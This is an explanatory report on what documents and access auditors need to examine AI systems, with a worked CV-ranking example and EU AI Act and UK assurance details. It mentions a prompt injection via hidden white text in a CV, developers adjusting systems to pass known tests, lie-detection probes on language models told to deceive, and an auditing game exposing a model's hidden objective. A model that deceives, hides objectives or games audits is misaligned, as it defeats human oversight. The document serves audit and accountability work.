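# Auditor access to AI developers' and deployers' documents: technical documentation, risk management records and impact assessments

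## What an AI audit is and what it examines

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated criteria. The auditor reports a conclusion and the evidence for it. Accountants have long audited company accounts in a similar way, and aerospace engineers have audited how the parts of an aircraft work together since the 1960s. An AI audit may examine a tool that ranks job applicants, a system that sets insurance premiums, or a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other companies build products on.

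An auditor can learn some things by using the system. Much of the rest is in the files of the auditee, the company or public body under audit, such as what data the developer trained on, which faults its staff found, and who decided to release the system anyway. An artefact is any document, record, dataset or log that comes out of building or using an AI system and can serve as evidence. An audit can establish only what its artefacts and tests allow, and the field has not settled how much evidence is enough. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reported that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit of the most powerful models.

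### An invented recruitment case

In a hypothetical case, a software vendor builds a CV-ranking tool on a model developer's general-purpose model. An employer uses the tool on 10,000 applications a year, half of them from women, and the tool shortlists 1,150 men and 850 women.

That is 23% of the men and 17% of the women, so a woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is about 0.74 times a man's. The gap is too large to be due to luck. If everyone had the same 20% chance, the difference between two groups of 5,000 would have a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/5,000 + 1/5,000)), or 0.8 percentage points. The actual difference is six points, which is 7.5 standard errors.

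The totals still do not show that the tool marks women down. Suppose it shortlists 26% of applicants for engineering posts and 16% for administrative posts, whatever their sex. If 3,500 men and 500 women apply for the engineering posts, and 1,500 men and 4,500 women for the administrative ones, the year's totals are 1,150 men and 850 women. An auditor needs the records of individual applications to tell whether this is what happened or whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

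The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classifies the three companies by what they do. It calls developers "providers" and covers providers of both AI systems and general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. The model developer is the provider of a general-purpose model. The vendor is the provider of a high-risk system, because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment among the uses subject to its main documentation and risk management duties. The employer is a deployer because it uses the tool in its own work. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, on the ground that technical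 standards and national authorities were not ready.

Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date has to meet the Act's duties for such systems only if its design later changes significantly. If one unit is sold before that date, the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A vendor that made its first sale in November 2027 and did not change the design significantly might never have to write the technical file that the Act requires, although replacing the underlying model with a newer one could well count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

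### Criteria, evidence, conclusion, independence

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization, provides a usable vocabulary for audits. It covers audits of management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. The guidelines can also be applied to other audits if the auditors have the special competence required.

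Criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the auditee's own policy. The choice of criteria can change the audit's result. One criterion for the recruitment tool could be that it must not rank women below equally qualified men. Another could be that the vendor must test for differences between the sexes before each release. A vendor that ran those tests would pass an audit against the second criterion alone, even if its tool still ranked women below equally qualified men.

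ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and can be verified. An engineer's assurance that "we tested for bias" counts only so far as the auditor can check it. Auditors normally work from samples because their time is limited, and how they sample limits the confidence anyone can place in the result. They compare the evidence with each criterion to produce findings, then weigh all the findings against the purpose of the audit to reach a conclusion. ISO also expects auditors to report any significant obstacles they met, which is important when documents are missing.

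Independence is a matter of degree. ISO asks that auditors be independent of the activity they audit wherever practicable, and free of bias and conflicts of interest in every case. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, goes further by scoring an audit on the three questions in its title and taking the lowest score as the grade. Under that rule, an audit by someone with no ties to the company still gets the bottom grade if the only evidence is the AI system's own account of what it did. The rule is severe, but it reflects that an outsider can depend on the auditee for every fact, which the term "independent auditor" tends to hide. The proposal lets AI systems gather evidence but reserves the final opinion for a named human.

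An audit also has to test at the right level. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) lists the conditions that aerospace audits traditionally meet. One is that auditors test at the level where the fault would occur, so a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system. The paper also cites a finding that over 57% of responsible-AI measures target the model, while only 3% target the full system. The employer would learn little about the ranking tool from a clean report on the general-purpose model, because the vendor's instructions to the model, its scoring rules and its cut-off all lie outside the model.

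### Evaluations, red-team exercises and certificates

People use "audit" loosely for several related activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or organisation, from verification, which checks whether a particular claim is true. An audit may involve both.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, for instance how accurately it extracts a work history from a badly formatted CV. The resulting number becomes audit evidence once someone has stated a requirement for it to meet. In a red-team exercise, people deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. They might hide a line of white text in a CV telling the model to put that candidate first. A trick that works reveals a real weakness, but how much a failure to find one shows depends heavily on the team's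 skill and how long it had.

Certification is a formal statement that an organisation or product meets a standard, and it usually rests on an audit. A certificate is issued only if the findings are favourable, whereas an audit can be sound even if its conclusion is damning. The scope of a certificate is also easy to misread. A management system certificate attests to orderly procedures, so a vendor could hold one even if its tool disadvantages women.

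The research literature is similarly loose. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept 58 that dealt with how systems fit together. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing method.

### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the company they audit, so they can question its engineers directly, and trade secrets stay inside the company. In 2015 an internal review at Amazon halted a CV-screening system that discriminated against women. *AI Auditing* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) credits the company for this but points out that nothing indicated what standard the reviewers had used to judge discrimination. Internal auditors may also examine only what they expect to pass, and the company decides whether anyone outside reads the results.

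A firm or non-profit that the company engages is further removed from it and can still see private material. But an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to keep findings narrow and positive. Farley and Lansang cite criticism of HireVue, which sells hiring software, for publishing selected findings from an audit that was already limited. Working closely with a company can also bias auditors, even without payment. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed in September 2026 to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, the law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that this was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

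Public authorities can use legal powers to conduct audits, without the invitation that other auditors need. EU law also provides for notified bodies, private organisations that a member state authorises to check certain products before sale. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes these bodies as evaluating hiring systems, among others. But under the amended law, the only Annex III uses for which a notified body may seek authorisation are biometric systems, such as remote identification, so the vendor of the CV-ranking tool would check its own compliance.

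Uninvited outsiders are journalists, academics and campaigners who examine a system without the company's consent. The news organisation ProPublica did this with COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and reported racial bias. The company cannot soften such outsiders' reports before publication, but it can cut off their access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, saying they had broken its terms of service. In the recruitment case, a campaign group could send the employer pairs of CVs that were identical except for a man's or a woman's name, but it would learn only who got an interview, not why.

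Sources use conflicting labels for these groups. Under ISO's terms, a first-party audit is internal, a second-party audit is done by an interested party, such as an employer auditing its vendor, and a third-party audit is done by a certifier or regulator. Farley and Lansang call uninvited auditors "third-party" and hired ones "external". A buyer who sees "third-party audit" on a vendor's website therefore learns very little without knowing who chose the auditor and who paid.

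### Levels of access

Auditors in the same position can have different levels of access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes three levels from software and security testing and adds two of its own.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, for example by submitting CVs and seeing how the model ranks them. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gives to its possible answers. White-box access gives the auditor the whole model. The auditor can inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values computed as it handles an input), and can fine-tune it, or train it further, to see what behaviour emerges. Casper and colleagues add "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot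 copy it.

Outside-the-box access, which they also introduced, covers information about the system's development and use: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and internal test results. It is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access, and on its own it does not let the auditor query the system. Someone with the vendor's complete technical file but no login can scrutinise the vendor's reasoning and data but cannot test the tool, while the campaign group with its paired CVs is in the opposite position.

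Other authors draw the lines between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning under white-box access, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts it under grey-box. Brundage and colleagues count training data as white-box material. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong, uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that runs someone else's model and holds the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but not the weights. An audit report that claims "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what the auditor saw, because readers can't tell from the term alone.

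### Kinds of artefact

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty kinds of source, from model weights and board minutes to user complaints. They group the sources largely by where an auditor would find them, but sorting them by what they can prove is more helpful for judging a conclusion.

| Kind of artefact | In the recruitment case | Can prove | Cannot prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | The vendor's technical documentation; the model developer's summary of its training data | What the company claims about the system and its performance | That the system in use matches the claim |
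| Records of decisions | Minutes, approval emails and tickets about a release | Who knew of a risk, what they chose, and when | That the choice was sound, or that anyone carried it out |
| Assessments of effects | The employer's study of how ranking could affect women who apply | Which people and harms the writers considered | What then happened to those people |
| Raw traces | Ranking logs, submitted CVs, prompts, training data, model weights | What went into the system and what it did in the logged cases | Why people built or used it that way, or anything nobody logged |

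Auditors learn most from these artefacts by comparing one kind with another. Suppose the vendor's documentation reports equal shortlisting rates for men and women in testing. The test logs would show whether the vendor ran that test, and on which version. An email from the week before release might show that a manager had seen a worse result and asked for a different sample of CVs. None of the three would be conclusive alone, because the documentation could have been accurate when written but be out of date, the logs could be genuine but cover only one job category, and the email could have an innocent explanation that the manager would give if asked.

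Auditors also need to talk to employees, who can explain what logs and minutes mean. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily". He exaggerates, since a ranking log records details that no employee could recall from memory.

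Raw traces are the most direct evidence of what a system did, and the easiest to lose. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that many of them, such as a model's activations or the exact text it was processing when it answered, exist only briefly and that companies rarely save them. Models also change, sometimes without notice to the companies that build on them. If the developer updates its model in June, an auditor who reruns January's job applications in December is testing a different tool from the one that ranked them. Unless the vendor or the employer logged the January rankings and the model version used, the auditor cannot determine with certainty from a later test how the tool ranked those applicants.

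## What information an auditor needs

The records an auditor needs depend on the question the audit has to answer. An auditor can identify them by supposing that the answer is bad and asking which records would then look different. For example, if the vendor of the CV-ranking tool skipped a bias test before a release, the test results would be missing from its files, though the tool's rankings might look normal. The vendor's paperwork could also be in order even if the tool ranks women below equally qualified men, a fault that would appear only in the records of individual applications.

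Four questions about the recruitment case call for quite different evidence:

| Question | Minimum evidence | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool treat men and women equally? | For each application: sex, post, qualifications, ranking and the version of the tool | Whether the gap between 23% and 17% comes from the tool or from the posts people applied for |
| Did the vendor follow its own procedures? | The procedure in force at each release, with dated test results and approvals | Whether staff ran the required tests before the release, afterwards or never |
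| Does the tool meet the law? | The date of the first sale, a history of design changes, the technical documentation, and the employer's records of how it uses the tool | Which legal duties apply, and whether the vendor and the employer meet them |
| Did the employer handle a rejected applicant's complaint properly? | The complaint and the reply, the complaints policy, the log of that application, and the notes of whoever reviewed it | Whether anyone looked at the application again before replying |

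To answer the legal question, the auditor first needs to know when the vendor began selling the tool. If that was before 2 December 2027, the vendor may be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties, and an auditor who did not know the date could spend weeks checking the technical file against rules that do not apply. Discrimination law would apply either way, and the auditor would need to return to the application records to check compliance with it.

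Small changes in a question also change the evidence an auditor needs. New tests may be enough to answer a question about the current version of the tool, but not one about last year's applicants. The more a question concerns the past, or what people knew and decided, the more the answer depends on documents that only the auditee holds. For example, an auditor could not learn how the employer handled the complaint from the general-purpose model's weights, even with the complete set.

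### Why queries may not be enough

In early 2024, publicly known external audits of leading AI models relied mostly on black-box access. Some in the industry thought this was appropriate. In 2021, while lobbying over the draft AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as input-output testing.

Casper and colleagues argued the opposite on three grounds: queries can cover only a few of the possible inputs, auditors can learn where to look from documents and other development records, and they cannot learn from outputs how or why a developer made its choices. The paper concluded that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and thorough outside-the-box access, and that even these do not guarantee rigour.

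The number of possible CVs is practically unlimited, so testing can prove that a fault exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that there are none. If an auditor submits 3,000 randomly chosen CVs and sees no serious error, the true error rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about one in 1,000, or ten applicants a year at this employer. Random CVs would also almost never contain hidden instructions to the model, so the auditor would not learn whether it follows them. Coverage matters much less for averages. To estimate the difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates, an auditor only needs enough CVs drawn at random from the right population.

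Casper and colleagues give examples of how documents show auditors where to look. If a developer trained a system on the judgements of an unrepresentative group of people, a record of who they were suggests which biases to test for. Internal test reports let auditors concentrate on what the developer left untested. Researchers who went through widely used training datasets found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Code and settings also save time, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months.

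In the recruitment case, an auditor who read that the vendor had tuned its tool on one engineering firm's past hires would know to start with the administrative posts. Examples like this show that such records can help, but not how often or by how much. The records can also mislead, because an auditor who plans tests around the vendor's own list of risks may miss the same risks the vendor missed.

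An auditor can learn some technical facts about a developer's choices from a system's outputs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite work in which researchers extracted training data and reverse-engineered characteristics of models through ordinary query access. But an auditor cannot learn from outputs who knew about a fault or why they released the system anyway. For example, two vendors could sell tools that produce identical rankings, even though one never tested for bias and the other found it and released the tool regardless. An auditor could distinguish the two only from test reports, minutes, emails or the people involved.

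The three premises support a narrower conclusion than the one Casper and colleagues draw. Questions about rare failures, causes or conduct require more than querying the system, but questions about average outputs may not, and Google had a point about those. Even then, queries can mislead an auditor, because a developer that knows which tests are coming can adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

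### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal and colleagues ran experiments on how much access auditors need, published in November 2026. They varied three resources together: access to the model, data (how many queries the auditor can make) and compute. A small neural network, which they call a probe, stands in for the auditor, and its size is the measure of compute. Their framework has seven steps:

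1. Choose an audit task and the quantity the auditor wants to know, ψ, such as the gap between two groups' shortlisting rates.
2. Choose a measure of success, such as the average error in the auditor's estimate of ψ.
3. Design a probe h that turns the information S the auditor can see into an estimate, ψ̂ = h(S). The researchers train it on cases where they know the right answer.
4. Define the resources and the amounts of each to try. A combination of amounts is r = (r₁, …, r_k).
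5. Train a probe at every combination and score it on cases it has not seen.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs and keep the best score at each combination, P(r).
7. Draw level curves, which join combinations with equal scores. If one curve joins "much access, few queries" to "little access, many queries", an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

P(r) is a lower bound, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The framework is for researchers rather than auditors in the field, because whoever runs it needs every level of access and the true answers.

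Goyal and colleagues applied it to three tasks:

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Measure | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Mean absolute error | Queries and probe size |
| Detect whether a developer reported the model's real response | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | AUROC | Model access |
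| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC | Access to one hidden layer |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the estimate and the truth. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output.

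In the fairness task, the gap is the absolute difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups, Δ = |E[f(x) | group 1] − E[f(x) | group 0]|. For the recruitment tool, that would be |0.23 − 0.17| = 0.06. The researchers got a wide range of gaps by training each classifier on its own synthetic data and rewarding some for a large gap and others for a small one. With the larger probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

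That makes sense, because the auditor can already see the outputs that determine the gap. The sample size limits the precision of the estimate. Suppose an auditor of the recruitment tool submits 100 CVs, half of them from women, and counts how many the tool shortlists. At a shortlisting rate of about 20%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/50 + 1/50)), or eight percentage points, which is larger than the actual gap of six. The auditor would need about 1,600 CVs to reduce the standard error to two points.

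The result does not show that an auditor can judge fairness without documents. A gap in averages, like the employer's yearly totals, does not reveal its cause. The probe's test inputs also came from the same population that the researchers used to define the true gap. A real auditor would have to learn what the employer's applicants look like, probably from the employer's own records, and so would have to request as documents some of what the experiment counts as data.

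Access mattered far more when the developer cheated. In the manipulation task, the auditor sends a query and the developer passes off the model's response to a different input as the answer. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose the closest input for which the model made the opposite prediction with similar confidence. A vendor could do the same by answering a query about a woman's CV with the result for a very similar CV that the tool had shortlisted.

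A probe given only yes-or-no predictions had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Averaged over all amounts of data and compute, access to the model's raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains raise the average only to about 0.69, so even an auditor who could see every layer would often have been fooled, at least with less data and compute. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

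The lie-detection task used real language models (versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The probes were trained on conversations in which a system prompt had told the model either to be truthful or to deceive, but their input did not include that prompt. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. With all the transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger raised the AUROC by at most 0.035.

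Those scores fell sharply on kinds of lie that the probes had not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance on one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one. More data often made the results on unfamiliar lies worse, and more access did the same for some lies, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples. An auditor rarely knows in advance what kind of deception to expect, so I would not use the 0.98 to predict how well a real audit would do.

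Goyal and colleagues did not vary access to documents, but they name documentation and logs as resources that others could add to the framework. People have argued that documents are valuable to an auditor, but nobody has yet measured that value in this way. The nearest evidence Goyal and colleagues cite is an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only query access did not. Because the successful team had both weights and training data, the game does not isolate the training data's contribution. A direct test would give several teams the same faulty tool, some with the technical file and some without, and count the faults each team found.

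Such a test might well show an advantage for documents in the manipulation task. A log of the inputs the model actually processed could expose a swapped response without access to hidden layers, provided the developer had not altered the log too.

### Two request lists

Auditors cannot wait for those experiments, and some have already written down what they want. The UK's data protection regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO. The ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* lists 94 kinds of document that an organisation may have to supply before auditors visit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose what internal auditors should see at the companies that build the most advanced models. They sort information into four kinds, a scheme they take from earlier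 work on outside reviews of these companies. The ICO does not use that scheme, but its entries fit it reasonably well:

| Kind of information | Examples from the ICO | Examples from Gomez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the organisation says it governs itself | Organisation charts, job descriptions, terms of reference for meetings | Organisation charts, board minutes, limits on acceptable risk |
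| Procedural: how staff are supposed to do the work | Product release process, change management policy, data labelling process | Internal procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods |
| Operational: what happens in practice | Breach log, documented trade-off decisions, reports on tests of human review | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records |
| Technical: direct evidence of how the system behaves | Results of bias and accuracy tests, performance dashboards | Model weights, system logs, evaluation results |

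About half of the ICO entries are policies, procedures, plans, templates, job descriptions and training materials, which suit a regulator checking whether an organisation manages personal data properly. The index also includes items an employer could easily overlook, such as any bias test results the supplier provided during procurement. An employer that bought the CV-ranking tool without asking for those results would have none to send.

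The index does not list model weights, source code or records of individual decisions, though auditors may ask for more once they arrive. From the listed documents alone, they could learn whether the employer had a process for testing human review of the tool's rankings, and what the tests found, but not whether the tool treated last year's applicants equally.

Gomez and colleagues cover the technical material in more depth and say what the auditor should do with each piece of evidence. The auditor searches the minutes of a company's board and risk committee for a system that the company released despite unresolved safety concerns. The auditor uses the company's safety framework to look for a decision that the framework actually stopped or changed. The auditor can use the model's weights to check cryptographically that the version the company tested is the version it released. A request for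 "all relevant documentation" doesn't specify how the auditor will use the documents, and it invites the auditee to send a large pile of policies.

Policies are weak evidence of what people do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents. It still left known vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers exploited them in a major data breach in 2017. At Boeing, audits related to the 737 MAX found that staff systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An auditor who read only the procedures would have missed the problem in both cases.

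Procedural documents can be enough when the question is narrow. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could fine-tune its gpt-oss-120b model to make it dangerous. METR worked from documentation of the method, without access to the weights or running its own tests, and recommended improvements. It could judge whether the method was adequate, but its review did not confirm the results.

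Gomez and colleagues accept that technical information is also the most dangerous to share, because a thief could misuse stolen weights. If a company withholds it even from auditors working under tight security, they say the auditors should offer only limited assurance (a lower level of confidence) and explain why. Neither their list nor the ICO's would serve as a universal checklist. Theirs is a proposal, and they report no trial of it at any company. The ICO's is in use, but for a different kind of audit.

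### The UK's attempt to set expectations

Firms that sell audits and other checks on AI systems have told the UK government that they often cannot get the information they need. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists this as one of four barriers to the industry's growth, alongside problems with quality, skills and innovation. The department counted more than 524 companies in the UK market.

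DSIT gives several reasons why auditors struggle to get information from clients. Clients worry about commercially confidential material such as training data, put commercial delivery first, or do not realise what risks their systems pose. Some do not know what an auditor needs and fear that handing over too much could create security and privacy problems. Others never set up a way to record and store information about their systems. Guidance could help vendors that are willing to share but unsure what to send, but it would help much less when a vendor has not kept logs or wants to conceal problems.

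The roadmap lists five kinds of information that auditors may need: the requirements that define a system's purpose and limits; its inputs and outputs; the algorithm and the model's parameters; the arrangements for monitoring and changing the system; and documentation of how the organisation manages it. DSIT also describes a range of access, from full white-box access down to "minimal access", meaning access to relevant documentation. That ranking is misleading, because an auditor checking whether the vendor followed its own procedures relies mainly on the documents and has almost no use for the weights.

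DSIT planned for a consortium to map what information different assurance services need, and then to use the map for best-practice guidelines. The consortium, led by BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS reports in *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* that the consortium's initial term is one year. One of its five workstreams covers information access and is due to deliver "Requirements on information access" in that year, according to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*.

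Little of the progress since then has been made public. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry advisory group, held a meeting on the roadmap in September 2026. Its announcement, *One year on* (2026), described the map as still underway and said the meeting would cover the remaining "sticking points". On 30 November, Buckley wrote in *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (2026) that delivery of the roadmap as a whole was "well underway", but did not announce a finished map or any guidelines. Companies may be free to ignore the guidelines once they are published, because the government has promised only to "explore levers" for putting them into practice.

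## What technical documentation should contain

EU law sets a minimum for technical documentation. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the vendor of the CV-ranking tool to write this file before selling the tool and to keep it up to date. The file describes what the tool is, how the vendor built and tested it, and how well it works. It has to show that the tool meets the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and give national authorities and notified bodies enough information to check. An auditor working for the employer can also use the list of required contents to decide what to ask for, although the file isn't intended for them.

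### The nine points of Annex IV

The list, in the European Commission's *Annex IV*, has nine points, which the July 2026 amendment left unchanged.

| Point | What the vendor must provide | What an auditor can test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | The tool's purpose and version, the software and hardware it works with, its user interface and the instructions for the employer | Whether the employer runs the version in the file, and for the stated purpose |
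| 2. Development | Methods, design choices, architecture, data, human oversight, planned changes, tests and cybersecurity | Whether the tests took place, on which data, and whether a rerun gives the same results |
| 3. Monitoring, functioning and control | Accuracy overall and for particular groups, limitations, foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the kind of input the tool needs | Whether the tool is as accurate for women as the vendor states, and whether the employer's CVs are the kind it can handle |
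| 4. Choice of metrics | Why the performance measures suit this tool | Whether a measure could look good while the tool ranks qualified women too low |
| 5. Risk management | A detailed description of the risk management system | Whether the vendor tested for the risks it identified |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the tool's lifetime | Whether every release appears, and whether the vendor tested again after each change |
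| 7. Standards | The harmonised standards the vendor applied, or its own solutions if it applied none | Whether the tool meets the requirements the vendor cites |
| 8. Declaration of conformity | A copy of the vendor's formal statement that the tool complies with the Act | Who took responsibility, when, and for which version |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | The plan for checking how the tool performs in use | Whether the vendor collected the data it planned to, and how it reacted to bad results |

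Point 2 is the longest and, for most audits, the most useful. The vendor must explain its main design choices and what it wanted the system to optimise. If the vendor built the tool to imitate one engineering firm's past hires, an auditor should be able to learn that here. The vendor must also describe where its training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned the data.

A description of the tool's architecture lets an auditor test each part separately. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) divides AI-assisted screening into five stages. Software extracts information from the CVs and job descriptions, converts it into lists of numbers, scores each applicant against the job and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter then makes the final decision. An auditor who suspects that the tool ranks women too low can check each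 stage in turn. For example, the extraction software might misread a career break as missing experience, which would make the scores unfair even if the scoring rule were fair.

Point 2 also requires test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". Because this covers every report, a vendor should not be able to file only its best result. If a manager ordered a second test after a bad result, both reports belong in the file. The auditor can check the reports against the logs to see whether any are missing.

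Point 6 covers changes "made by the provider", which here means the vendor, so it arguably misses updates the model developer makes to the underlying model. To find these, the auditor should also compare the versions of relevant software, which the vendor has to list under point 1, with the model developer's release dates.

Point 7 covers harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a company can follow to be legally presumed compliant. These standards are late, and a vendor that has none to apply must describe its own solutions in detail. Auditors of the first files may therefore have more to read and less to compare it with.

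The Commission must adopt guidance and a template for point 9 by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for recruitment tools. That deadline is in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the non-profit Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has a guide to the whole file that includes worked examples.

Annex IV does not require model weights, source code or the rankings of real applicants, so even a complete file would not show why the employer shortlisted men and women at different rates.

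### One test result, written twice

A vendor can cover every point of Annex IV in words that nobody can check. Suppose the file contains the sentence "Extensive testing showed that the tool is 92% accurate." The auditor cannot tell which version the vendor tested, whose CVs it used or what counted as a correct answer. An auditable entry for the same test could look like this:

| Item | Entry | What the auditor can do with it |
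|---|---|---|
| Version | Tool 3.2, running on the model developer's release of 4 October 2027 | Compare it with the version the employer used |
| Test data | Test set 7, version 2: 4,000 CVs, half of them from women, none used by the vendor to build the tool | Obtain the same CVs and look for duplicates in the vendor's training data |
| Correct answer | Two recruiters, who saw neither names nor rankings, judged 400 men and 400 women suitable | Ask other recruiters to judge a sample |
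| Result for suitable applicants | The tool shortlisted 340 of the 400 men (85%) and 300 of the 400 women (75%) | Rerun the test and compare |
| Result for unsuitable applicants | The tool shortlisted 100 of 1,600 men and 60 of 1,600 women | Rerun the test and compare |
| Date and signature | 14 January 2028, head of testing | Check that the test came before the release, and question the person who signed |

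The vague sentence is true. The tool was right about 340 suitable and 1,500 unsuitable men out of 2,000, and about 300 suitable and 1,540 unsuitable women out of 2,000, which is 92% for each sex. But it rejected 25% of the suitable women and only 15% of the suitable men. The standard error of that ten-point difference is √(0.8 × 0.2 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or 2.8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 suitable applicants of each sex, the standard error would have been eight points and the auditor could not have ruled out chance.

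Point 3 requires the vendor to give accuracy for the groups it intends the tool to be used on. The vendor could appear to meet this requirement by reporting 92% for both men and women. The choice of metric under point 4 matters because most applicants in the test were unsuitable, so a tool could score well on accuracy mainly by rejecting people. A tool that rejected all 4,000 would have scored 80%.

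The longer entry could also be wrong, but it commits the vendor to details that an auditor can try to disprove. For example, the recruiters may share a prejudice that affects how they read a career history, even without a name at the top. The vendor may also have run the test five times and reported only the best result.

### Retention and the simplified form

Once the high-risk duties apply, the vendor must keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the tool goes on the market. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 18* gives the same period for the declaration of conformity and the vendor's quality management system documents.

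The article does not mention old versions of the file. Because Article 11 requires the vendor to keep the file up to date, a vendor might overwrite it at every release and believe it had complied with both articles. An auditor examining last January's rankings needs the file as it stood then, so an employer would do well to save a copy of whatever the vendor sends with each new version.

Smaller vendors can provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. This option was already open to small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 staff, and the July 2026 amendment extended it to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 (both categories also have financial limits). A company that takes this option must use a form that the Commission has to draw up, and notified bodies must accept the form. Article 11 sets no deadline for the Commission to produce it. Companies can simplify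 how they provide the information, but the list of elements in Annex IV still applies. An auditor should not treat a short file from a small vendor as suspicious, but can still expect it to cover accuracy for women.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

The vendor depends on the model developer for most facts about the model underneath its tool. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires model developers to write documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The regulators are national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, and they receive the documentation on request. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, unless the model is one of the most capable, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk.

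The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the information for companies that build on the model: the tasks the developer intends it to perform, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, the technical means of integration, and the type, origin and curation of the data. Springlex's *Annex XI*, the list for authorities, adds the training process, computing power and energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, it also includes evaluation results and adversarial testing, such as red-team exercises.

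Developers that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) can record most of this on one form. For each item, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* indicates who should receive it. A selection shows how much less the vendor gets than the AI Office:

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
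|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
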